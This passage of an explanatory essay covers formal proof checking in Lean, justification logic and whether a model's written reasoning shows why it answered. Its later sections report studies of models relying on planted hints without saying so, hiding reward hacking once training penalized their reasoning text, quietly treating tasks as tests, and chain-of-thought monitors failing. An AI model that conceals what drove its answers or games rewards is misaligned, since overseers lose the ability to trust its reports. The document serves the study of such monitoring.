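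Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the build derives that statement from Claude's version. A reader who trusts the checking programs needs to read only Mathlib's statement and its definitions, which concern whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses many other definitions, some of them narrower than usual. For example, it proves Ribet's theorem, one of the main steps, only in the special case it needs. An unusual definition within the proof can't weaken the final result, because the final statement doesn't mention it. But anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result has to read its definitions too.

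*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes a larger project, on a theorem whose statement takes much more reading. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version with 43.1 million lines. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations and report that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

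This step-by-step check found problems that human readers had missed or left uncorrected. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but in 34 places the Lean proof had to depart noticeably from the published record. The most serious problem concerned an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Axiom's proof uses a different argument.

The theorem needs a definition for each of the 18 families and 26 exceptions, and the kernel cannot check whether these definitions match what mathematicians mean. If the definition of a single family were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept it. A group theorist therefore has to compare the definitions with the standard ones.

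A library requires still more reading. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, which other people and AI agents can import into their own proofs. A library has no single final statement, so users have to check the meaning of every definition their own results mention.

### Why someone has to read the list of axioms

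In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. By mid-November nobody had run these tests systematically on the OpenAI papers.

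A bug in how Lean handled text let it accept a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company Trail of Bits found the bug and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). For a one-character slice at an enormously distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The company's researchers used the definition to prove that the slice was empty and the compiled program to prove that it was not. From this contradiction they could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual blue checkmarks.

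The fake proof used a command that accepts the output of a compiled program as an axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and its list for the fake proof contained the three standard axioms and a fourth from the compiled program. In LP terms, the proof was valid relative to a constant specification that nobody should have accepted. The comparator's second test catches this automatically if someone has decided which axioms to permit. Xena also mentions a bug that did affect Lean's soundness, and an independent kernel such as nanoda offers some protection against such bugs.

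### From table cells to verified claims

A claim about the world needs premises that no mathematical library contains. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes a system called EG-VAR that takes them from data tables. Suppose someone asks which crater in a table of lunar craters has the largest diameter. The system works as follows:

1. A language model writes the question as a Lean goal with blanks for the answer. The goal requires a crater, a diameter and verified evidence that this crater has the largest diameter.
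2. The model asks for data. An ordinary program finds the row with the largest diameter and reads the name in that row. It adds both results to a Lean file as axioms.
3. The file also contains rules for this particular table, which Ren calls lifts. One of them states that if a row has the largest value in a column, and the "name" cell in that row contains a certain name, then the crater with that name has the largest value.
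4. The model fills in the blanks and proposes a proof from these axioms and rules.
5. Lean's kernel checks the proof. If it passes, the system publishes the answer with the label VERIFIED. If not, the model sees the error message and can try again. When it runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

The model can't add axioms, so it can't invent a cell or a rule. Anyone with the Lean file, the definitions and the log of tool calls can repeat the check without running the model.

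In the invoice example, suppose a table lists issue dates and payment periods but has no payments column. Then no cell supports U, "nobody had paid by 10 April", and no lift leads to it, so the system should abstain rather than answer that the invoice was overdue. VeriCoT, the checker for ordinary prose, would instead look for support for U in common sense.

### What EG-VAR's results measure

Ren compared EG-VAR with the same models working without proofs. The first column of the table covers 120 questions from TableBench, a benchmark about data tables. For the other columns, Ren changed one or two cells in real tables to contradict well-known facts. The large changes included cutting Italy's economic output to $50, and a small one lowered Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634. An answer counts as right if it agrees with the altered table.

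| | Original tables, Sonnet 4.6 | Large changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Small changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Large changes, Haiku 4.5 | Small changes, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees only the table | 107 of 120 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Model has the same tools as EG-VAR | 114 of 120 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| EG-VAR | 120 of 120 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

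Every wrong answer on the altered tables would have been right in the real world. Sonnet sometimes relied on what it had learned in training even after a tool had returned the altered figure. Starting the question with "According to the table below" corrected some of these answers but not all. Haiku, a smaller model, followed the table every time once it had tools, so the proofs brought it no improvement. The panels are also small, with 20 questions each and one run per question.

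We should treat the perfect score on the original tables with more caution, because EG-VAR received a Lean goal for each question and the other setups did not. A group of language models had written these goals in advance, and had selected the 120 questions because they seemed unambiguous. A formal goal removes any doubt about what the question means, so the goals may account for some of the six extra right answers. To separate their effect from that of the proof checker, we would need to give the model with tools the same goals but no checker.

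Results were weaker when a model had to write the goals itself. With Sonnet, EG-VAR answered 101 of the 120 questions correctly, 13 fewer than Sonnet with the same tools but no proofs. With the larger Claude Opus, it answered 105 correctly. In four cases for Sonnet (3.3%) and two for Opus (1.7%), the goal did not match the meaning of the question, a translation error that Lean cannot detect. Five of the supposedly unambiguous questions were ambiguous, and two had wrong answers in the benchmark. In the remaining cases the system produced no answer, which is better than a wrong one if a person can take over.

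VERIFIED therefore means that the answer follows from the table by approved rules, but the answer may still be false. On the altered table, EG-VAR can prove that Monte Rosa is higher than Mont Blanc. That is the right result for a system that reports what a source contains, but it completes only half of the premise check, because someone still has to decide whether to trust the source.

The lifts also have to be right. One table of country populations has 63 of them, and if one lift uses the wrong column as the country's name, Lean will certify wrong answers. Language models proposed and reviewed the lifts, with some human supervision. Ren lists the lifts among the parts that users must trust, along with Lean's kernel, about 1,000 lines of Lean definitions and the program that runs the tools. However, experts can check each lift once and reuse it for every later question about the same table.

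### How close is graded evidence to a justification term?

EG-VAR gives each piece of evidence one of four grades: Verified, Supported, Plausible or Speculative. A grade can go down but never up, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Ren describes this graded evidence as "operationally close to a justification term" in Artemov's sense. The table compares the two, using the main definitions from EG-VAR's Lean code.

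| Feature | Justification logic | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a claim | t:F | e : Evidence g w, where g is the grade and w the claim |
| Using a rule | s·t, where s is itself a reason for the rule | a lift applied to evidence |
| Pooling reasons | s+t | no counterpart |
| Reason about a reason | !t:(t:F), in LP and J4 | no counterpart |
| From reason to truth | t:F → F, in LP and JT | no counterpart |
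| Strength of a reason | none | four grades |

The first two rows are the closest match. For the crater, let x be the evidence about the row with the largest diameter, y the evidence about the name in that row, and k the lift. The evidence for the answer is then k applied to x and y, which has the same shape as the LP term (k·x)·y. We can take either expression apart to see what the conclusion rests on.

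J and EG-VAR handle the lift differently, though. In J we would write k:(F → (G → H)), which makes k a reason for the rule, and we could ask how good a reason it is. In EG-VAR the lift is an axiom that turns Verified evidence into Verified evidence, and it has no grade of its own. If the curators are unsure whether the "name" column really identifies the crater, they can record that doubt only by lowering the grade of the result.

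EG-VAR keeps claims about the world in a separate type from Lean's own propositions, so evidence for a claim never becomes a Lean proof that the claim is true. This is a good choice for documents, because two tables that disagree can both supply evidence without making Lean's logic inconsistent. Without a step from evidence to truth, the system is closer to J than to LP, though it adds grades and leaves out sums.

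The grades are largely untested, because all the experiments concern Verified answers. They also follow the weakest-premise rule, which can make a long argument look safer than it is.

### Ranking web pages with justification logic

Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”*, written in December 2023, proposes a more direct use of justification logic, as a checker for chatbot answers. It builds on a method that breaks an answer into short questions and looks them up on the web. If a chatbot writes that the physician John Russell Reynolds was born in London in 1820, the checker asks whether he was born in London and whether he was born in 1820. Šekrst adds a label to each result that shows what kind of source it came from:

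- t₁: scientific journals, government pages and edited encyclopedias such as Britannica
- t₂: reliable sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia
- t₃: established news organizations
- t₄: social media
- t₅: blogs, forums and other unverified websites

The paper includes sample code that finds the rank by looking up the website's address in a list. It reports no experiment, so we don't know whether the method would catch more errors than an ordinary web search.

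The code ranks the website but doesn't check the claim. In Šekrst's sample data, the search result is a Wikipedia snippet that gives Reynolds's year of birth as 1854, but the function would label the page t₂ whether it supported or contradicted a birth year of 1820. The earlier step, which reads the page and answers the question, has to determine correctly whether the page supports the claim, and justification logic cannot replace that step.

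Šekrst then assigns each operation of justification logic a role in the checker. Application lets the checker infer G without a new search if it has stored a highly ranked reason for "if F, then G" and another for F. Šekrst expects such inferences to be rare for simple questions.

The proposal uses the sum operation to raise a statement's rank, so that two t₂ sources bring it closer to t₁. But as with Pandžić's stop sign, the sum axiom does not make a reason stronger, and the checker has no information about whether one encyclopedia copied the other.

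Šekrst also suggests that enough low-ranked sources might together count as a high-ranked one. A false rumour could then rank as high as a journal article by spreading through enough forums. Šekrst seems aware of this danger, having warned earlier in the paper that the number of justifications is not a reliable measure of truth. The ranks could still be useful without this rule, for example to show readers where each claim comes from.

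Šekrst's proposals for the two remaining operations don't match what those operations do either. For the checking operation, Šekrst suggests repeating the search with a second search engine. In LP, !t is a proof that t proves F, and we can compute it from t alone. A second search may find the same page again or a new reason for F, but neither result shows that the first page supports F. For the operation "?", which gives a reason to believe that t does *not* justify F, Šekrst suggests looking for a page that answers "no". Such a page is a reason for ¬F, but it doesn't show that the first page failed to justify F.

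### Programs that record their own history

Logicians have also used LP to design programming languages. Francisco Bavera and Eduardo Bonelli developed one in which a program can inspect a record of its own execution. Ricciotti and Cheney describe this language in *Strongly Normalizing Audited Computation* (2017) and explore justification logic as a foundation for auditing programs.

The idea combines LP with the Curry-Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. In a programming language built this way, a program's type can contain the program's own code, much as t:F contains the proof t. If running the program turns its code from s into t, the type still mentions s. The language therefore keeps a trail, which is a proof that s = t built from the steps that led from s to t.

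Bavera and Bonelli's language lets a program read this trail while it runs. They outlined how to use this for access control that bases a program's permissions on everything that has called it so far. For example, a function that deletes files could stop without deleting anything if code from an untrusted website appears in the trail. They proved that running a program preserves its type but gave only a partial proof that every program in the language eventually stops. Ricciotti and Cheney call the system "somewhat complex".

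Unlike a proof of the answer, a trail records what the program did. This works well when people can understand each step, such as "function f called function g". A trail of a language model's computation would consist of billions of multiplications and additions. It would be accurate, but nobody could tell from it whether the model had used the dates on the invoice or the stamp.

### What would LP add to Lean?

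Anthropic, Axiom and Ren all chose Lean for checking, and there is a strong case that LP would add nothing. Lean has quantifiers, numbers and a large library, all of which LP lacks. A programmer can also define LP inside Lean, by representing its terms and formulas as data and then defining "t proves F" by LP's axioms and rules. The formula t:F becomes an ordinary Lean statement about that data, which we can negate or use as a premise. Logicians have already formalized provability logic in a proof assistant, so formalizing LP should be quite feasible. Users could then express everything that LP can, and would still have to trust only Lean's kernel.

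The best argument for LP is that it can distinguish between proofs of the same proposition, which Lean deliberately treats as equal. If O, "the invoice was overdue on 10 April", is a Lean proposition, then the argument from the dates and the argument from the stamp are equal proofs of O, so we can't write a Lean theorem about what follows if O rests on the dates rather than the stamp. A separate program can still read the two stored proofs and list their axioms. In LP, we can write such a theorem because (y·x):O and (w·z):O are different formulas.

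This loss matters a great deal for claims based on documents, though it rarely matters to mathematicians, who usually care only whether a theorem has a proof. EG-VAR's code gives this argument some support. Ren defined evidence as a type of data instead of a proposition, and Lean does not treat all data of the same type as equal. Ren had to build something close to a small justification logic to keep track of reasons inside Lean.

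LP's notation could also help when AI agents rely on each other's checks. When the Fermat proof was complete, several Claude agents separately queried the platform and saw that it had marked the theorem as proved. Let t be the proof, F the theorem and m the platform's record. The agents then had m:(t:F), a reason to believe that t proves F. They did not yet have a result from checking t themselves, and querying the platform again only returned the same record. A format that expresses this difference would show which agents had checked a proof and which had only seen a record that it was proved. Lean can store the same information if someone designs a data type for it, and justification logic provides a design whose properties logicians have already studied.

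It is harder to find a use for the realization theorem here. A developer might write a rule with boxes, such as "if the system has verified D and has verified that D implies O, then it has verified O", and use realization to work out how to build the evidence for O. But the developer could also write a function in Lean that combines the two pieces of evidence, and Lean would check that its result is evidence for O.

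## Does a checked reason show why the model gave its answer?

Lean and EG-VAR check arguments. A separate faithfulness check is still needed to show whether the model gave its answer for the reasons it stated. Philosophers distinguished between having a reason and acting on it long before the question arose for AI systems.

### Having a reason and answering because of it

Suppose two clerks handle the invoice with the OVERDUE stamp. Both have read the dates and know the payment rule. One works out the due date and concludes that the invoice was overdue. The other relies on the stamp and never works out the date. The dates and the rule give both clerks a good reason for the conclusion, but only the first clerk believes it for that reason.

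Epistemologists say both clerks have propositional justification, which means they have good reasons for the belief, whether or not they use them. Only the clerk who did the sum also has doxastic justification, which requires that the belief rest on those reasons. The link between a belief and the reasons it rests on is called the basing relation.

Philosophers disagree about what this relation is. On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it in the right way. "In the right way" is needed because a reason can cause a belief by accident. If the dates remind the second clerk of a holiday, and this puts him in a good mood that makes him trust the stamp, then the dates helped cause his belief without being his reason for it. A rival account requires the person to regard the reason as a good one. It is hard to say what that would mean for a language model,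 but we can test whether a reason helped cause the model's answer.

Action theory draws a parallel distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, which a person acts on. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The step check and the premise check deal with normative reasons, while the faithfulness check tests for the model's counterpart of a motivating reason.

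### Why t:F has no place for the cause

Suppose a user sends the file to a model and adds, "I'm fairly sure this one is overdue." The model answers "overdue" and gives the usual rationale about the dates, but without the remark it would have answered that the invoice was not late. A second model gets the file without the remark, works out the answer from the dates and writes the same rationale.

A translator turns both rationales into (((r·x)·y)·u):O, with the same reasons for the same four premises. The checker therefore receives identical input in the two cases and has to accept both or reject both. This is true of LP, J and Lean, and of any other checker that sees only the argument.

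Fitting's models have the same gap, because t:O requires only that t is evidence for O and that the person believes O. Both conditions hold for the clerk who went by the stamp, even when t is the term built from the dates. Neither condition requires the evidence to have produced the belief, so t:O expresses propositional justification plus belief, which is less than doxastic justification. Artemov's set of accepted justifications comes closer to doxastic justification, but someone still has to find out which argument belongs in it. Realization doesn't help with that, because the reason it constructs need not be the agent's.

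We can still use J to write a sentence about the cause. Let K stand for "without the user's remark, the model would have answered differently". Then e:K is a formula of J that means e is a reason for K, but e has to come from an experiment on the model.

### Changing the input

The obvious test is to change one thing in the file and run the model again. The table shows what three models would answer for four versions of the invoice. One model relies on the dates, another relies on the stamp, and either is enough for the last.

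| Version of the file | Relies on dates | Relies on stamp | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late by the dates, stamped | overdue | overdue | overdue |
| Late by the dates, no stamp | overdue | not overdue | overdue |
| On time by the dates, stamped | not overdue | overdue | overdue |
| On time by the dates, no stamp | not overdue | not overdue | not overdue |

All three models give the same answer on the original file, shown in the top row. Removing the stamp identifies the model that relied on it alone, but not the one for which either the stamp or the dates are enough. To identify that model, we also have to change the dates while leaving the stamp in place.

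Researchers began running such tests on chains of thought in 2023. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. When this pushed models towards a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to the chain of thought or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Lanham's team found that models differ widely in how much they rely on the written steps, and that larger models seemed to rely on them less.

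These were older models that wrote out steps when prompted. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured some answer or a message that appeared to leak the answer key. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For many combinations of model and hint, the rate was below 20%.

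Training for correct answers on harder problems at first raised the rate, which then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also trained models in settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

These percentages cover only questions on which a planted hint worked, so they don't mean that three quarters of all rationales are false. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in ordinary use. A rationale that omits the hint may also be partly accurate, if the model's reasoning on the merits left two answers open and the hint tipped it toward one.

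Counting mentions of the hint is also a crude measure. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a language model judge to sort chains of thought into three groups: those that never mention the hint, those that mention it without relying on it, and those that use it as a reason in at least one step. A rationale that reads "the user thinks this is overdue, and the dates confirm it" goes into the second group, because it relies on the dates. But if the model would have given the opposite answer without the hint, this rationale is misleading even though it mentions the hint. The judge classifies only what the text presents as a reason, so checking whether the hint changed the answer requires a comparison with a run without the hint.

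In most of these studies the hint led to a wrong answer, which a premise check or a step check might have caught. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests a case that is harder to catch, where the hint is correct. The hint is "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer and "but I'm not sure." The paper keeps a question only if the model got it wrong without the hint and right with it, and only if the chain of thought contains no trace of the hint. It discarded just three cases in which the model openly deferred to the user. In the cases it kept, comparing the answer with an answer key would not reveal the hint's influence, and neither would checking the argument if its steps are valid, as in the invoice example.

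### Rationalizations without a planted hint

One objection is that hints are artificial. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) avoided them by asking models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a consistent lean towards "yes" suggests that something other than the facts produced the answers. The failure rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, so the problem was already rare in the better models of that time.

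*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for failures using prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It tests explanations of what a model did with counterfactual experiments, which change the prompt and compare the results. In one case the small model Qwen3-8B picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and gave the show's fame as the reason, which the paper classes as unfaithful. The paper also found many cases where the chain of thought gives no wrong cause but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the answer from it. Formal checking would catch some of these omissions, unless the translator supplied the missing premise.

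Written steps can also contain errors that don't affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes solutions to mathematics problems in which an intermediate step is wrong but the final answer is right, because the model corrected the error without writing down the correction. The step check would rightly reject such a rationale, but the model didn't use the rejected calculation. A model may also write surplus steps long after its answer is settled, which Boppana and colleagues call "performative" reasoning in a 2026 study cited by Du and colleagues.

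### What happened when training penalized the written reasoning

If rationales are sometimes incomplete, developers might try to improve them by training on them directly. An accident at Google involving reward hacking shows one way this can go wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions.

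Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that during training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

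Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the decline. It was a small run that did not feed into any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

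Training a model by rewarding rationales that pass the step check would also act on the text, as Google's penalty did. The reward would favour valid arguments, but a model can learn to write these without relying on them. The evidence from Google is indirect, because the penalty targeted admissions and did not reward validity, but it shows that the text can change while the behaviour it is supposed to describe does not improve.

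### Where the written steps have to carry the work

The best defence of chains of thought is that a model sometimes needs them. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, explains that a single pass through the network is broad but shallow, so it can give a quick answer but usually can't do long calculations. If a task needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model has to put some of its intermediate results in the text, so the text is part of what causes the answer.

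Experiments support this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought and measures whether the model carries them forward. It finds that how much the written steps affect the answer depends on how hard the task is. On some problems the model bypasses the inserted error, which it could do if it had reached the answer another way. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes other research in which answers depended more on the written steps when the problem required more computation or when the model had been trained for reasoning. Du and colleagues cite two further studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

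But the argument covers only the work that the model needs to write down. Suppose the contract in the invoice example is unclear about whether "30 days" means calendar days or working days, and the model has a thousand invoices to go through, with holidays in several countries. It can't do this in one pass, so its answer depends on the dates it writes down. The user's remark that the invoices are probably overdue may still have led it to count calendar days. Every written step would then contribute to the answer, but the cause of the most influential choice would be missing from the text. In the formal version, the remark would have influenced only r, the reason for the rule, and not the rest of the term. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports that reading the text can fail as a safeguard even on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning.

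The range of tasks that need written steps is also shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Design changes could speed this up. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Models have been able to do the sum in the original invoice example, 3 March plus 30 days, in a single pass for years, so the argument from necessity never applied to it.

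### Where the answer comes from the checked term

A system can also be built so that the reason causes the answer. The model proposes only a term, and a separate program works out what the term justifies and publishes that as the answer. If we replace the term, the published answer changes, and if the term fails the check, the program publishes nothing. EG-VAR works roughly this way, since it publishes only what a proof accepted by Lean establishes.

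Perrier calls a correctly typed chain of thought a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness", but a certificate issued after the model has given its answer shows only that a well-formed calculation leads to that answer. The model could have guessed the number and then written a program that fits. The certificate would be justified if the system discarded the model's answer and ran the program to get a new one.

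This is a complete solution for a single published claim. The answer causally depends on the term, although this is a property of the whole system and not of the language model inside it. We also do not need to know why the model proposed that term. Mathematicians treat the Fermat proof this way, since an agent's reasons for trying one lemma before another have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. The solution also addresses part of the worry about the next ten thousand invoices, because each of them would have to pass the same check.

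The design still lets the model influence which terms exist. Suppose the user complains about one customer, and the model then writes correct terms for that customer's late invoices and none for anyone else's. Every published answer is true and has the right cause, but the list as a whole is unfair, and no check on its entries will show this. The comparison from the table would show it, by giving the model the same invoices with the customers' names exchanged and seeing whether the list changes. The model also chooses how to formalize an unclear contract, unless people have fixed the rules in advance, as Ren's curators did with the lifts for each data table.

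The design can't help with questions whose answers can't be derived from agreed premises. If someone asks whether to extend credit to a customer, a term can support the figures in the recommendation, but the recommendation itself usually depends on a judgement that nobody has written down as a rule.

### Reasons assigned to neurons

If the text doesn't reliably show what caused the answer, researchers can look inside the network. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others, with a numerical strength. Their method builds on Leitgeb's theory, in which reasons can be added together.

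It starts with a set of sample inputs and their correct labels, and identifies a proposition with the set of samples for which it is true. A neuron's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations on all the samples. To find out how strongly the neuron supports a proposition A, we multiply the probability of each sample by e raised to the neuron's activation on it, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then:

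strength = ½ log (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before)

If two of four equally probable sample invoices are overdue, and a neuron has activation 1 on those two and 0 on the others, the neuron raises the odds of "overdue" from 1 to e, or about 2.7, and supports "overdue" with strength ½. In one of Hornischer and Leitgeb's examples, a neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with strength 2.36. That multiplies the odds by about 112, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 93%. For a group of neurons, we add their vectors.

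They tested the method on LeNet, a classic network that recognizes handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always changed its answer. Pushing it towards a particular digit was harder, and succeeded about 60% of the time for all but three digits. Because these tests intervene on the network, they provide evidence of what causes its output, which reading a rationale cannot.

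This method treats a proposition as a set of samples, so two propositions that are true of the same samples are the same proposition. If every overdue invoice among the samples has a stamp and no other invoice does, a neuron supports "the dates show it is late" and "it has a stamp" with the same strength. To separate them, the samples must include invoices for which only one of the two is true, like those in the middle rows of the table. Terms in justification logic make finer distinctions. The method also has no counterpart to that logic's application operation.

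### Turning internal activity into text

The method needs someone to choose the propositions in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that doesn't. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations h from some point in the network and writes a description z of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

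FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After initial training on summaries of text the model has read, the tools score 0.3 to 0.4, and they later reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee a true description. The measure doesn't require z to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean, so two copies of a model could in principle agree on a code. The starting point and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the text readable but don't ensure that it is accurate, so the researchers had to test accuracy separately. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". At the end of the first line, before the model had written the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the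 rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and made matching changes to "habit" and "carrots". They then converted the old and new versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When the change was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool found signs that Claude was treating a task as a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, though Claude almost never wrote this down. The tool found such signs in under 1% of ordinary conversations. In another trial, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without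 it.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Mistakes about the text are easy to catch, but Anthropic warns that similar mistakes about the model's reasoning would be much harder to find. Its researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

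According to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team considers turning activations into text one of the more promising methods, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it. However, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Outside evidence is also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* tested interpretability tools on the explanations it had collected and found no measurable benefit, either for ordinary answers or for a model that reasons in writing first.

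Other tools extract single concepts instead of whole descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts represented at a network's intermediate layers. In their tests, it was better than earlier versions at finding the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning, though they call the work preliminary. For the invoice, such a lens might show "2 April" just before the model answers, which would suggest that the model had worked out the due date even if it had not written it down.

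### Could these tools supply premise terms?

In x:D, x is the reason for a premise about the invoice. A description of the model's activations can't serve as x. If the activations contain "issued on 3 March", we learn something about how the model read the file, but the invoice may have a different date, so we should look at the invoice instead.

The tools can supply reasons for sentences about the model, such as K, the sentence that the model would have answered differently without the user's remark. A description that mentions the user's opinion just before the answer is some reason for K. Removing that part of the activations and getting a different answer is a better reason. Running the model again without the remark is usually the best and easiest test, when it is possible. Any of these can be the e in e:K. The logic has to be J or something similar, since LP's factivity axiom would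 make every invented description true. The reasons should also have probabilities, because even the edited rhymes came out as planned only half the time.

The argument about the invoice does not need e:K, because O follows from r, x, y and u whether or not K is true. A system could publish both results, (((r·x)·y)·u):O for the invoice and e:K for the model. In the hint example, a reader would then see a sound reason for the answer and evidence that the model had not relied on that reason.
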